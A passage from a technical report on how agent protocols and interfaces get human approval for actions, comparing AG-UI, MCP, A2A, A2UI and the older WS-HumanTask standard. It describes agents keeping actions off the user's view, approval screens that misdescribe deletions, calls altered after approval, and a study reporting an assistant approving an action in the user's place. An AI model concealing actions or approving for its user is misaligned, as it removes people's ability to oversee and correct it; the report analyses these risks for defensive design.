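The manager changed only the body, but the application sends back all three arguments because edited arguments completely replace the originals. Merging them would make deletions ambiguous. If the draft had copied in the finance director and the manager removed that line, the agent could treat the missing line as "no change" and copy in the director anyway. With full replacement, the agent should run exactly the arguments the manager approved.

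With full replacement, an application that shows only the body for editing might return only the body, leaving the email without a recipient. The schema above would accept that reply because it does not list which arguments are required. The schema in AG-UI's own email example does not list them either. The agent should therefore check the edited arguments against the tool's normal requirements before sending anything.

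In the second run the agent does not repeat the tool call. It sends only the result, under the original identifier `mail-1`. A full record of the email is therefore spread over two runs:

| Record | Where it is | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | `TOOL_CALL_ARGS` in run 5 | Lunch for 30 |
| Decision | `resume` in the input to run 6 | Approved, changed to 24 and no nuts |
| Outcome | `TOOL_CALL_RESULT` in run 6 | For example, "Email sent" |

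The decision is the easiest part to lose because the application sends it to the agent, so it is not one of the agent's events. An auditor who had saved only those events would find a proposal for 30 people followed by "Email sent", and could reasonably conclude that the caterer had received an order for 30. The agent can prevent this by copying the run input into an optional field of its `RUN_STARTED` event. Otherwise, the host has to save its own inputs.

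The last row is also only the agent's report. A result of "Email sent" does not show which version was sent, so a careful developer would have the tool return the text it sent.

### How much more than a yes-or-no prompt?

The biggest improvement over a Confirm button is that the manager can correct a request without starting over. The Agent Client Protocol's permission request has a fixed set of options, and MCP's forms have to be flat, but an AG-UI interrupt can describe an answer of any structure, including a list of dishes with a quantity and a note for each. The application has to turn that description into a usable form, and AG-UI leaves the design to the application or to a separate standard for agent-generated screens.

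However, the manager's edit to the email changed only the arguments of one tool call. The shared state may still contain a headcount of 30 and a total of 420 euros, although 24 lunches cost 336. Unless the agent updates the state to match the edit, it could request a deposit for the larger order. A good application would show the manager the old headcount next to the edited email, or have the agent recalculate before it does anything else.

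AG-UI improves observability more than directability. The manager can watch the agent read the wrong week's calendar, argument by argument, but cannot send it a correction until the run ends. The manager can stop the run, and version 1.0 has an outcome for runs stopped on purpose, but that means ending the whole run to correct a date. The project's overview mentions steering an agent with real-time input, but lists it under "today & upcoming", and the specification doesn't provide for it because each run takes only one input. Frequent short runs would give the manager more chances to intervene, but would also mean more interruptions.

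### What the agent can keep off the screen

According to AG-UI, the event stream is the user's only view of the agent, but the protocol doesn't require the agent to report all its actions there. An agent that paid three deposits during a run would still conform if it sent only `RUN_STARTED`, a message and `RUN_FINISHED`.

Whether the manager can approve a tool call before it runs depends on where the tool runs. If the application runs the tool, it can hold the call until the manager agrees, whatever the agent does. If the tool runs on the agent's own servers, the call is visible to the application only through the stream, possibly after the tool has started. The manager can then approve or refuse the call only if the agent ends the run with an interrupt. The payment in the lunch order runs on the agent's servers, so the assistant's developer would have to build the interrupt into the agent,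 and no setting in the application could replace it.

Many agents also ask questions in older formats. An old AG-UI page describes an early proposal that allowed one question per run, with a free-form payload and no schema for the reply. The connector for LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, can produce the current format, but developers have to turn it on. By default it sends a custom event called `on_interrupt`, because older applications stop resuming when they receive the new outcome. An application that checks only for the new outcome would miss this event. Because AG-UI treats a missing outcome as normal completion, the application would show the manager a completed run and no question.

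According to CopilotKit's *Headless Interrupts*, the way an interrupt arrives depends on the agent's framework. Support for AWS Strands, Amazon's agent framework, uses the new outcome directly, whereas CopilotKit's *Pausing the Agent for Input* lists AG2 as not supporting interrupts. TanStack's libraries can read its older approval events, which, according to TanStack, do not allow edited arguments or deadlines. If the agent sent these older events, the manager could approve or refuse the email for 30 people but could not change the number to 24.

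Version 1.0 does not remove these differences by itself. It is compatible with earlier versions in both directions, so an old agent and a new application can exchange events without errors. But whether the manager can see and answer a question still depends on the format the agent uses, so developers need to test approvals with every framework they connect.

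## What did earlier web-service standards specify for human tasks?

An AG-UI interrupt can carry a deadline, but if the office manager is on vacation when the deposit question arrives, nothing in AG-UI, A2A or MCP sends it to a colleague. Companies had the same problem in the 2000s, when they automated whole business processes and found that some steps still needed a person. In response, a group of software vendors wrote two specifications, BPEL4People and WS-HumanTask, which set out who may answer, by when, and what happens if nobody does.

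### Automated processes that needed a person

The Business Process Execution Language (BPEL) describes a business process as a series of calls to web services, which are programs that other software can call over a network. A bank could use it to process mortgage applications, for example, but BPEL had no step for a manager's approval, which a loan above a certain amount might need. Cover Pages, an online reference on markup standards, cites an admission by BPEL's committee that the language "was not designed for human workflow."

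To work around the gap, vendors typically had a process call an outside task service and wait for a message that the person had finished, according to Method and Style's *BPEL4People Revisited*. In other products, human tasks were built into a workflow system, so no other application could create them. People also wanted a single to-do list for all their work, but the list and the software behind it often came from different vendors, as SAP (2007) pointed out.

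IBM and SAP proposed a solution in a white paper in July 2005. In June 2007 they published version 1.0 of both specifications with Active Endpoints, Adobe, BEA Systems and Oracle. Software AG and Sun Microsystems joined the six in sponsoring a committee at OASIS, a standards consortium, in January 2008. WS-HumanTask went through four public reviews between December 2009 and July 2010, according to OASIS (2010). Version 1.1 of each document became a Committee Specification on August 17, 2010, which means the technical committee approved it. Neither document became a full OASIS Standard, which is a higher status.

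BPEL4People adds a "people activity" to BPEL so that a process can include a human step. WS-HumanTask defines the task itself and lets any application create one, with or without BPEL. WS-HumanTask is therefore the closer precursor to the human-input primitives in agent protocols.

### Roles

Suppose the office manager pays the caterer's 200-euro deposit with a personal card and claims it back. The office manager is also one of the company's four expense approvers. The expense system creates an approval task. A program called a task processor manages the task and supplies the approvers' to-do lists.

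OASIS's *Web Services* (2010), the specification of WS-HumanTask 1.1, defines seven roles. Six of them apply to the task itself:

| Role | In the expense claim | What the role allows |
|---|---|---|
| Task initiator | The office manager | Created the task, and may see its progress |
| Potential owners | The other three approvers | Claim the task |
| Actual owner | Whichever approver claims it | Do the work and give the answer |
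| Excluded owners | The office manager | Nothing on this task, whatever other roles the person has |
| Stakeholders | The head of the department | Oversee this task, forward it and deal with missed deadlines |
| Business administrators | The finance team | The same, for every task of this type |

The seventh role, notification recipient, is for people who only need to know that something has happened, such as a missed deadline.

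A developer can assign people by name, by a group that the task processor looks up in the company directory, or by an expression that reads the task's data. The expense system could use an expression to exclude whoever submitted the claim. Exclusion supports the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person has to check a decision. Exclusion overrides the other roles, so in this example the office manager cannot even open the task's history.

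If the directory lookup fails or finds nobody, the processor must still create the task, which then waits until a business administrator nominates someone. The processor must also ensure that every task has at least one stakeholder and one business administrator, so that someone is responsible for a task even if it has no owner.

### States and operations

A new task starts in the Created state. It becomes Ready when several people could take it, or Reserved if there is only one candidate. The main operations then move it as follows:

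| Operation | What it does | State afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Makes one potential owner the actual owner | Reserved |
| Start | Begins the work | InProgress |
| Release | Returns the task to all potential owners | Ready |
| Delegate | Gives the task to one named person | Reserved |
| Forward | Replaces the sender with other people on the list of potential owners | Ready |
| Suspend | Pauses the task, optionally until a set time | Suspended |
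| Skip | Drops the task without a result, if its definition allows this | Obsolete |
| Complete | Returns the person's answer | Completed |

A task can also end as Failed if its owner reports that the work could not be done, as Error if a technical fault occurs, or as Exited if the application that created it no longer needs the result.

An approver who rejects the claim completes the task with the outcome "Reject" rather than failing it. The expense system therefore has to read the outcome as well as the state, as it would with an MCP form or an AG-UI interrupt.

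The task's definition can forbid delegation, or limit it to the existing potential owners or another listed group. If it does neither, the owner may delegate to anybody. That default is risky for approvals, because an approver could hand the claim to a colleague with no authority over spending.

### Deadlines and escalation

WS-HumanTask has two kinds of deadline. A start deadline is the time by which someone must begin the work, and a completion deadline is the time by which the task must reach a final state. Both are measured from the task's creation. If a deadline is missed, the processor carries out one or more escalations, each of which either notifies people or reassigns the task.

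Escalations can have conditions. In OASIS's example, no one has started work on an insurance claim after three days. If the claim is for less than 10,000 euros, the potential owners get a reminder, and the regional manager also gets a notice if the claim has high priority. If the claim is for 10,000 euros or more, the processor reassigns it to an employee named Alan.

### The expense claim from Monday to Wednesday

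The definition of the office manager's approval task could look like this, without the details of how the expense system calls it:

```xml
<htd:task name="ApproveExpense">
  <htd:peopleAssignments>
    <htd:potentialOwners>
      <htd:from logicalPeopleGroup="expenseApprovers"/>
    </htd:potentialOwners>
    <htd:excludedOwners>
      <htd:from>htd:getInput("ExpenseClaim")/claimant</htd:from>
    </htd:excludedOwners>
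  </htd:peopleAssignments>
  <htd:delegation potentialDelegatees="potentialOwners"/>
  <htd:deadlines>
    <htd:startDeadline name="notStarted">
      <htd:for>P2D</htd:for>
      <htd:escalation name="toDirector">
        <htd:reassignment>
          <htd:potentialOwners>
            <htd:from logicalPeopleGroup="financeDirector"/>
          </htd:potentialOwners>
        </htd:reassignment>
      </htd:escalation>
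    </htd:startDeadline>
  </htd:deadlines>
</htd:task>
```

The directory lists four expense approvers. The processor removes the office manager, which leaves Ana, Ben and Carla. `P2D` means two days.

| Time | Event | State | Actual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The expense system creates the task | Ready | None |
| Monday, 11:00 | Ben claims it | Reserved | Ben |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | The start deadline passes, and the processor reassigns the task to Dana, the finance director | Ready | None |
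| Wednesday, 10:00 | Dana starts work | InProgress | Dana |
| Wednesday, 10:10 | Dana approves the claim | Completed | Dana |

When Ben claimed the task on Monday, Ana and Carla could no longer take it, but the start deadline kept running because it is met only when the task reaches InProgress. This protects the office manager from an approver who claims a task and forgets it. However, if Ben had clicked Start on Monday and then gone on vacation, the start deadline would no longer have applied and the task could have waited indefinitely, so a careful developer would also add a completion deadline. The two days are calendar days, so a task created on Friday evening would escalate on Sunday unless the developer wrote an expression that follows the company's working days.

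The processor records each of these changes in the task's history, with the time, the task's state, and its owner before and after. When a person acts on the task, the entry can name them, and the entry for Dana's approval can include her answer. An auditor could see that Ben had the task for almost two days and that Dana made the decision.

### When the process or the task ends early

Suppose the office manager withdraws the claim on Tuesday. If the expense system simply deleted its own record, Ben might still spend time checking the receipt. WS-HumanTask prevents this with a coordination protocol that links the expense system and the task processor:

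1. When the expense system requests the task, it includes an address where the processor can register.
2. The processor registers, and the two programs exchange addresses for messages about the task's life cycle.
3. If the expense system no longer needs the result, it sends an `exit` message, and the processor ends the task and any unfinished subtasks.
4. If a person skips the task, the processor sends `skipped`, so the expense system does not wait for an answer that will never come.
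5. If the task breaks down for technical reasons, the processor sends `fault`.

The protocol is optional. An application can call a human task like any other web service, but then it cannot control the task's life cycle or withdraw the task. An MCP server is in a similar position to Ben, since a client that gives up on a question never repeats its call.

### What the agent protocols leave out

The table compares WS-HumanTask 1.1 with the current versions of the three agent protocols. It covers only what each protocol standardizes, since developers can add any of these features themselves.

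| | WS-HumanTask | MCP | A2A | AG-UI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | By name, group or expression | None; the question goes to the client that made the call | None; the client may ask another person for authorization | None; the question goes to the application that started the run |
| Exclusion | Excluded owners | None | None | None |
| Deadline | To start and to complete | None for the user's answer | None | `expiresAt` on an interrupt |
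| Escalation | Notification or reassignment | None | None | None |
| Delegation | Yes, with limits on who may receive the task | None | An agent may pass an authorization request to its own client | None |
| History | A list of events that includes changes of owner | None | Messages, if the agent keeps them | The event stream, though the host may have to save the answers |

Most of the gaps arise because the agent protocols treat the user as whoever is at the other end of the connection, while WS-HumanTask allows for several people who might take on a task. Asking whoever is connected works well for a question such as which menu to choose, but it works badly when the person who starts a job isn't allowed to approve it, which is a common rule for spending money.

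### What became of the standards

The committee continued to fix reported defects and released a corrected draft of WS-HumanTask for public review in September 2012, according to OASIS (2012). OASIS closed the committee on November 7, 2016.

Several vendors supported the specifications or promised to. Active Endpoints sold an add-on for human tasks, Adobe put BPEL4People on its product roadmap, and Intalio advertised a workflow suite based on it. Informatica's product documentation page *WS-BPEL Extension for People (BPEL4People), Version 1.0* also describes the specification. Most of this evidence comes from the vendors' own marketing, and there seems to be no published count of how many organizations used either specification or how often tasks moved between different vendors' products.

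BPEL4People drew criticism early. InfoQ's *WS BPEL4People Announced* (2007) asked whether anyone needed another standard in the crowded "WS-*" family. It also quoted Microsoft's John Evdemon, who had co-chaired the BPEL committee and hoped the vendors would fix problems such as "people resolution", or working out which people should get a task. An analyst in eWeek's *BPEL Gets Human* thought BPEL4People was on the right path but wanted better tools, and said rival approaches had put pressure on BPEL's own adoption.

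WS-HumanTask's complexity was a problem. The first version ran to 133 pages, and a draft of version 1.1 had reached 215 by June 2010. The specification also relied on six others. The committee recognized that many people who needed work done, such as a team that wanted a shared to-do list, could not write a full task definition. It therefore added the "lean task", which has a fixed interface and a simple list of fields for text, numbers, dates, yes-or-no answers and choices. MCP's flat forms, designed about fifteen years later, have nearly the same fields.

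### Do these failures argue against copying the standard?

Copying the whole specification would defeat MCP's aim of keeping servers easy to build. A developer who only wants to ask for a headcount should not have to define stakeholders and escalation rules, and most questions in agent software go to a person who is already at the screen.

But the history of WS-HumanTask gives little reason to think that roles, deadlines or escalation were bad ideas. The standard was tied in practice to BPEL, so competition with BPEL would have hurt it however good its roles were. The available evidence is not enough to separate the effect of that competition from the effects of complexity, weak tools and design faults.

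A more specific problem is people resolution, the step that finds who should handle a task. WS-HumanTask defines how to name a group of approvers but leaves the company directory, and how to search it, out of scope. OASIS's *WS-BPEL Extension for People (BPEL4People) Specification Version 1.1* (2010) also requires both sides to use the same scheme of user identifiers when a process chooses people for a task. A single company can arrange that, but the caterer and the office manager's employer probably cannot, and the employer has no reason to show a caterer its staff directory.

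An agent protocol could avoid the problem by letting the originator describe the approver it needs without choosing the person. The payment provider might request "someone who may authorize 200 euros, by noon on Thursday". The employer's software would then exclude the requester under its own rule, find Dana, and escalate if she did not reply. The protocol would need a deadline, a field for the required authority and a way to report who decided. The roles and the directory would stay inside the employer's system.

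In the original debate, *BPEL4People Revisited* similarly observed that the easy option was to standardize the external task service and leave BPEL unchanged. IBM and SAP rejected this option, partly because they wanted human tasks to be full parts of a process rather than calls to an external service. Agent protocols have less need for such integration because an external task system can already connect at their pauses.

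### The 2026 draft on agent-human interaction

One current proposal, *An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026), takes people assignment, ownership and delegation from WS-HumanTask; tasks and their states from A2A; and tool calls and input-required results from MCP. It does not change the message formats of any of the three. It also borrows from a robotics standard and from a model for recording where data came from.

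The document is an Internet-Draft that one person submitted to the IETF, dated August 18, 2026. It describes itself as a discussion document and "intentionally incomplete". It expires on February 19, 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it. It defines no wire protocol, so two companies could follow it and still be unable to exchange messages.

The draft's main idea is to separate responsibility for a task from carrying it out. An "assignment" links a task to the person or agent responsible for it, who can accept or decline. A slow reply from a person does not by itself mean that the assignment or the work has failed. The draft also distinguishes the responsible party from the "actor" that sent a message, so a record could show that the assistant sent a reply for which the office manager was responsible.

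If Ben delegates an expense claim to Ana under the older WS-HumanTask standard, Ana becomes the owner at once and Ben no longer has the task. In Okutomi's design, Ana receives an offer that she can decline, and Ben stays responsible even if she accepts. This makes it harder for a task to get lost between two people, but Ben cannot fully hand it over before going on vacation.

In the draft, answers are entries in a permanent record. If the office manager tells the caterer to expect 30 people and later corrects this to 24, the second entry points to the first and both remain. Changing an order already in progress takes a separate, newly authorized request, so a late correction cannot silently alter a payment. The draft has no escalation rules of its own, so the expense claim would not have moved from Ben to Dana under it.

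Okutomi also keeps people out of the searches that agents use to find one another. A person has to opt in, and consent covers one requester, purpose, channel and period. An agent that finds a match receives an identifier that hides the person's identity and, after further approval, a link to a relay instead of a phone number or email address. *A2H* (2026) instead proposes a "Human Card" that includes people in agent discovery, so that an agent can find and contact someone when it needs help. That could suit a service whose staff expect such requests. For the deposit, Okutomi's approach is safer, because the caterer only needs an answer from the right person and the employer can find that person itself.

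As of August 18, the design's public code handled assignments, the record of answers and the opt-in matching of people, but tracking of work in progress existed only in development code. The public version also could not look up the result of a request after a connection failed. If the office manager's approval got through but the confirmation did not, the assistant could not check before sending the approval again.

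## Does the person see what they are approving?

In the WS-HumanTask example, the expense claim reached Dana, who had the authority to approve it. But her approval means little if her screen misdescribed the claim. An approval screen is faithful if it matches what the system will execute and includes the consequences that matter to the decision. A screen can meet only the first condition, for example by showing the right amount for the caterer's deposit without mentioning that it is nonrefundable.

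Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to tidy up the company's database of past orders. The assistant's agent proposes a tool call, and the manager sees "Archive old records?" above two buttons. The call is:

```json
{
  "name": "purge_records",
  "arguments": { "table": "orders", "before": "2024-01-01" }
}
```

If the manager approves, the tool permanently deletes 1,204 rows. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen, since the model that wrote the summary may simply have misread the tool's description. A screen can be unfaithful in three ways:

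| Failure | What the manager sees | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | "Archive old records?" | The tool deletes the records |
| Omitted content | "Delete old records?" | The tool deletes 1,204 rows that have no backup |
| Change after approval | "Delete 1,204 orders from before 2024?" | The call that runs has a cutoff of 2025 and deletes more |

Better wording can prevent wrong or omitted content, but it cannot stop the call from changing after the manager has clicked.

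### Who writes an approval screen?

The text on the screen can come from the agent's model, the server or the host:

| Author | Example | Where the information comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's model | "Archive old records?" | The conversation and the tool's description | The model can misdescribe its own call |
| MCP server | "Permanently delete 1,204 orders?" | The server's database | The user has to trust whoever runs the server |
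| Host | `purge_records`, table `orders`, before 2024-01-01 | The call itself | The names and values may mean little to the user |

An approval dialog often mixes text from the agent or server with elements from the host application. In the Agent Client Protocol, the agent writes the title and the button names, and the editor draws the dialog around them. In an MCP form, the server's message appears inside the host's window. The person approving cannot tell whose words they are reading unless the host marks the source. *Approve What, Exactly?* cites reports that approval texts in deployed products have misled users about pending actions.

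In the reference design in *Approve What, Exactly?*, a gateway program on a different machine from the agent creates the approval card from the tool call. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box labeled as untrusted. The manager can still read the agent's reason for the action, but the facts on the card do not depend on the agent's wording.

A host or gateway can do this only for calls that pass through it, so the assistant cannot show such a card for the catering agent's payment call.

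### Showing the call and its effects

To draw a screen from the actual arguments, the host fills a fixed template with the tool's name and inputs from the request it is about to send. The word "archive" then appears only if it is in the call. The template has to include every argument that affects the result. *Approve What, Exactly?* requires that two different calls never produce the same card. A card listing only the first three of forty files would break this rule, because another call with the same first three files would look identical.

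A prompt can show the exact arguments without showing what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. In the purge, the arguments don't include the number 1,204 because it depends on what is in the database that day.

A dry run can supply the missing number. The server works out what the call would do and returns a preview without carrying it out. Counting only the matching orders might miss some deletions, because the database may be set up to delete linked invoices too. To include those, the server could perform the deletion inside a database transaction, count everything it removed and then undo the transaction. The server cannot undo an email or a payment, so the preview has to describe the action instead, for example by listing a payment's amount,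 payee and refund terms.

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools make consequences and reversibility clearer to users. For the purge, a card that combined the arguments with a dry run could look like this:

```
Permanently delete 1,204 orders
Table: orders      Dated before: January 1, 2024
Also deletes: 311 linked invoices
Can be undone: No
Agent's explanation (not checked): "Archive old records"
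```

The preview is only as reliable as the server that produces it. A host can check the table and the date against the call, but it has to rely on the server for the two counts. The host should therefore show the person which lines came from the server.

### Tying the approval to the call

The host can detect a change after approval, such as a cutoff moved from 2024 to 2025, by using the same kind of digest that an MCP server can put in its request state. The host computes the digest from the call it displayed, stores it with the manager's approval and checks it again just before the call runs. It first has to put the tool name and arguments into a canonical form, because JSON fields can appear in any order. Otherwise, a harmless reordering of `table` and `before` would change the digest. If the manager edits the arguments while approving them, the host has to compute the digest from the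 edited version.

The gateway in *Approve What, Exactly?* stores the approved call and runs that copy, so the agent cannot submit a different one. The user's phone signs the digest with a passkey, a secret key the agent cannot reach.

Existing products often lack this protection. *Approve What, Exactly?* audited ten agent runtimes (the software that runs agents) and could measure how eight of them tied approvals to calls. In four of the eight, other software or stored data could change what ran after the approval. None of the ten appeared to produce an approval record that an outsider could verify.

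A matching digest shows that the arguments are the same, but the effect can still change. Suppose a colleague imports 56 old orders between the preview and the click. The digest still matches, but the tool deletes 1,260 rows instead of 1,204. The server's developer could prevent this by adding an argument such as `"expected_rows": 1204` and canceling the deletion if the count differs. A list of row identifiers would be safer, because one order could replace another without changing the count. Either way, the arguments would describe the expected effect, so the digest would cover it.

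### What you see is what you sign

Designers of digital signatures faced the same problem long before agents. Software computes a signature from a document's bits and the signer's secret key. For the signature to be meaningful, the signer should have seen what it covers, a requirement known as "what you see is what you sign".

Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call this statement "intrinsically wrong" because a signer never sees the bits, only one of their possible representations. An XML document, for example, may need a stylesheet to turn its data into a readable page, and a different stylesheet could hide a clause without changing the signed data. Scheibelhofer, in *What You See Is What You Sign*, therefore held that the display of XML documents must itself be trustworthy.

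In *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents*, Soderstrom (2014) examined a sample of real applications and concluded that the problem was still open. Soderstrom proposed defining the document as a visual impression and signing exactly that. This could work for a contract, which people read and courts interpret. It would not be enough for the purge, because the database runs the call, not the picture of it, and someone would still have to show that the two matched.

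Passkeys have a similar problem. According to *Approve What, Exactly?*, a passkey signs a value that can contain the digest, but the device does not display that value, so the user sees whatever the web page shows. The signature can prove that the manager's phone signed a particular digest, but not that the manager read "1,204 orders".

European payment rules, the model for *Approve What, Exactly?*, handle a narrower case well. They link the code that authorizes a remote payment to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. Signed payment mandates apply a similar idea to purchases by agents. The amount and the payee are most of what people need to know about a payment, although the caterer's deposit also has refund terms, which they would leave out. Tool calls in general have no such short list of fields, and their consequences often depend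 on data outside the call.

### Do better screens lead to better decisions?

Sometimes the person approving an action needs to know what happened in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is correct, so a screen showing the exact arguments would reveal nothing wrong.

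Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people using each screen. Every participant decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
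| The above, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed the user's instruction word for word and a short description of the combined effect. For the invoices, the participant read that the attachment came from raw rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The screen highlighted the log entries that supported this description but did not label the request as a violation, so the participant still had to judge it.

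Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organizing it is less certain. After adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

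Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. On average, half the requests they saw contained a violation. Violations are much rarer in ordinary use, where approval fatigue would probably make people less careful.

The software that supplied the consequences did better when it could block actions itself. It kept its own record of which files came from which data and compared each proposed action with the user's instruction. In simulated tasks with two small open models, it cut the number of runs with unauthorized effects from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks. When some records were missing, the software caught 64% of multistep violations instead of 86%. Records would normally be missing in a chain like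 the lunch order, because the catering company has no reason to share its agent's log.

A permission setting can also mislead users about when an agent will ask for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they chose "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. The browser's console showed the call was labeled `approvalRequired: false`. They concluded that a model sometimes approved actions in the user's place, and they found no way to turn this off except by removing access to the tool. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, had a visible switch for automatic review, which was off by default.

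An email draft does little harm, and Michael and Roesner could not inspect the products' internal code. Still, a misleading setting is worse than a vague prompt in one respect, because a manager who relies on the setting sees no prompt and so has no chance to notice the mistake.

### MCP Apps and the sandboxed frame

So far the host has drawn the screen, even when it included text from a server. With MCP Apps, the server can supply the whole screen. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced MCP Apps in January as MCP's first official extension. For the purge, the server could show the 1,204 orders in a table, and the manager could sort and filter them and untick any that should stay.

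Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, specify how it works:

1. The server declares an HTML page and links it to one of its tools.
2. When the agent calls that tool, the host fetches the page and displays it in a sandboxed frame, a part of the window that is isolated from the rest of the application.
3. The host gives the page the tool's arguments and, once available, its result.
4. When the user clicks something, the page can ask the host to make another tool call.

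The page must run in a sandbox, where it cannot read the host's cookies or alter the host's own dialogs. By default it cannot contact any outside address, and the host must block every domain the server has not declared.

The page has to go through the host to call a tool, post a message in the chat, open a link or change the information the model receives about the user's choices. The host can log or refuse any of these requests. The specification also allows the host to ask for further approval, but does not require it. A click on "Delete" in the server's page could therefore trigger a tool call without the host asking the user to confirm it. The server could not detect whether the user had confirmed the call, because it receives only an ordinary call, according to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's Ruby library.

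A server can reserve some tools for its page and hide them from the model. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* suggests this for things like refresh buttons and form submissions. A host that checked only the model's calls would miss the page's calls to these tools. A page can also exchange data directly with any domain the server has declared. If the payment provider's page charged the deposit that way, the host's log would contain no tool call for the payment. The host can prevent this by blocking the domain.

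Because servers declare their pages in advance, a host can inspect the HTML before anyone uses it. But the numbers arrive later, so the host cannot use this inspection to check whether a figure such as "1,204 orders" is true. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that a page can still display misleading content, and advise hosts to mark the frame's boundary clearly. The sandbox protects the host's software and data, but the manager still has to judge whether the page is accurate.

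### A2UI and the trusted catalog

In A2UI (Agent to UI), the agent sends a description of the screen as data, and the host builds the screen from a catalog of components it already has, such as cards, buttons and text fields. The host therefore doesn't run the server's code. According to A2UI, the basic catalog contains 18 components and 14 functions. Messages can travel over AG-UI, A2A or MCP. The A2UI specification (2025) lists version 1.0 as a release candidate and recommends version 0.9.1 for production.

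A company can also write its own catalog, which could make it harder for an agent to leave out important details. The manager's employer could define a deletion card with required fields for the number of rows and whether the action can be undone. The host would then reject any deletion card that lacked them. However, the host could not check that the number was correct, and an agent could still describe the deletion in an ordinary text component if the catalog included one.

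A2UI does not check that a button's label matches what the button does. The label is one component, and the event the button sends to the agent is a separate field. The agent can also update the displayed data at any time, so the row count could change just as the manager clicks. A developer can reduce this risk by linking the displayed count and the event to the same stored value. The host looks up that value when the manager clicks, so the agent receives the count the manager had on screen and can compare it with the current one.

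The larger problem is that the click is not tied to any particular tool call. According to A2UI's *Handling User Actions*, the agent usually turns the event into a hidden text query for its language model. The model then chooses a tool and writes the arguments. The manager may have clicked "Delete 1,204 orders", but the model could still get the date wrong. A host should therefore treat the click as a request and ask for approval when the agent proposes the actual deletion.

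In version 1.0, a catalog can mark a function as requiring a user gesture, as it does for the one that opens a web address. The agent cannot trigger such a function remotely, and the host must block it unless the user has clicked or tapped something.

### Generated screens or plain ones?

Supporters of generated interfaces begin with the point that text can be slow. A2UI's introduction gives the example of an agent that books a restaurant table by asking for the day and then the time in separate messages, when a single form with a date picker could collect both. Model Context Protocol describes a software deployment form that shows additional security options when the user chooses "production". It also describes a contract viewer with highlighted clauses that the user can approve or flag.

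These benefits extend to approvals. A manager who could sort the 1,204 orders by customer might notice that 40 of them belong to an open tax audit, which no line of the JSON would show. A general-purpose host cannot design a good screen for every tool, but the server's developer knows which details matter. But the case for generated screens rests on examples like these, and neither project's introduction includes measurements of whether people decide better with them.

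Plain screens drawn by the host have different advantages: they look the same every time, their facts come from the call, and the party that wants the approval does not control the layout. The two projects also differ on how visible the boundary between host and agent should be. Google's *Introducing A2UI* promotes output that always feels native to the application, while A2UI criticizes HTML frames as "visually disjointed". A visible boundary is useful for approvals because a native look makes the agent's words harder to distinguish from the host's, though that look is pleasant on a restaurant form.

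For actions that are hard to undo, it is probably best to use both the server's page and a confirmation from the host. The manager could work through the orders in the server's table, untick the 40 that the auditors need and click "Delete". The page would then request a tool call listing the remaining 1,164 identifiers. The host would count them, show a plain card with the number and the word "permanently", and tie the manager's approval to that exact list. This adds one click, which is reasonable for a permanent deletion.

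MCP Apps supports this arrangement because the page's tool call passes through the host. With A2UI, it works only if the host also sends the final tool call. If a remote agent deletes the records from its own servers, the host never receives the list of identifiers, so its plain card can only repeat the agent's description.

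## How can an agent tell whether a person or a program answered?

An accurate approval screen helps the manager only if the host displays it. The assistant could instead answer the question about the 200-euro deposit itself, and the payment provider's server would receive exactly the same reply:

```json
{ "approve_deposit": { "action": "accept", "content": { "approved": true } } }
```

The manager may have read the question and clicked a button. A script may have answered under the employer's spending rule, or the assistant's model may have inferred from the conversation that the manager would agree. The provider would probably want to treat these cases differently, but nothing in the reply distinguishes them.

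### What the reply formats record

The Model Context Protocol defines `accept` as the user's explicit approval, but the reply has no field identifying who answered and no evidence that anyone saw the question.

Under Model Context Protocol's rules for retried calls, the client gathers answers "from the user or other sources". This wording also covers sampling and other requests that no person has to answer, so it doesn't permit clients to invent approvals. But a reply to an elicitation looks the same whether a person or a program supplied it. Even `cancel` doesn't prove that a person responded, because it also covers cases where the browser failed to load.

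The server's check of the user's identity does not help, because software that answers by itself uses the same account as the manager.

Agent Client Protocol adopted MCP's reply actions, so it has the same gap. Its elicitation proposal also describes clients that store earlier answers and suggest them next time. If an editor fills in last week's answer and the developer presses Submit, a person has submitted an answer that the software chose.

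A2A's label for replies is easier to misread. Suppose the payment provider runs an A2A agent, and the catering agent answers its question without asking anyone:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-9",
    "taskId": "deposit-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Yes, go ahead with the 200-euro deposit." }]
  }
}
```

The `ROLE_USER` label is correct. According to section 4.1.5 of the A2A specification and Google Cloud's reference pages, it shows only that a message came from the client. The catering agent is the payment agent's client, so every message it sends to the payment agent has this label.

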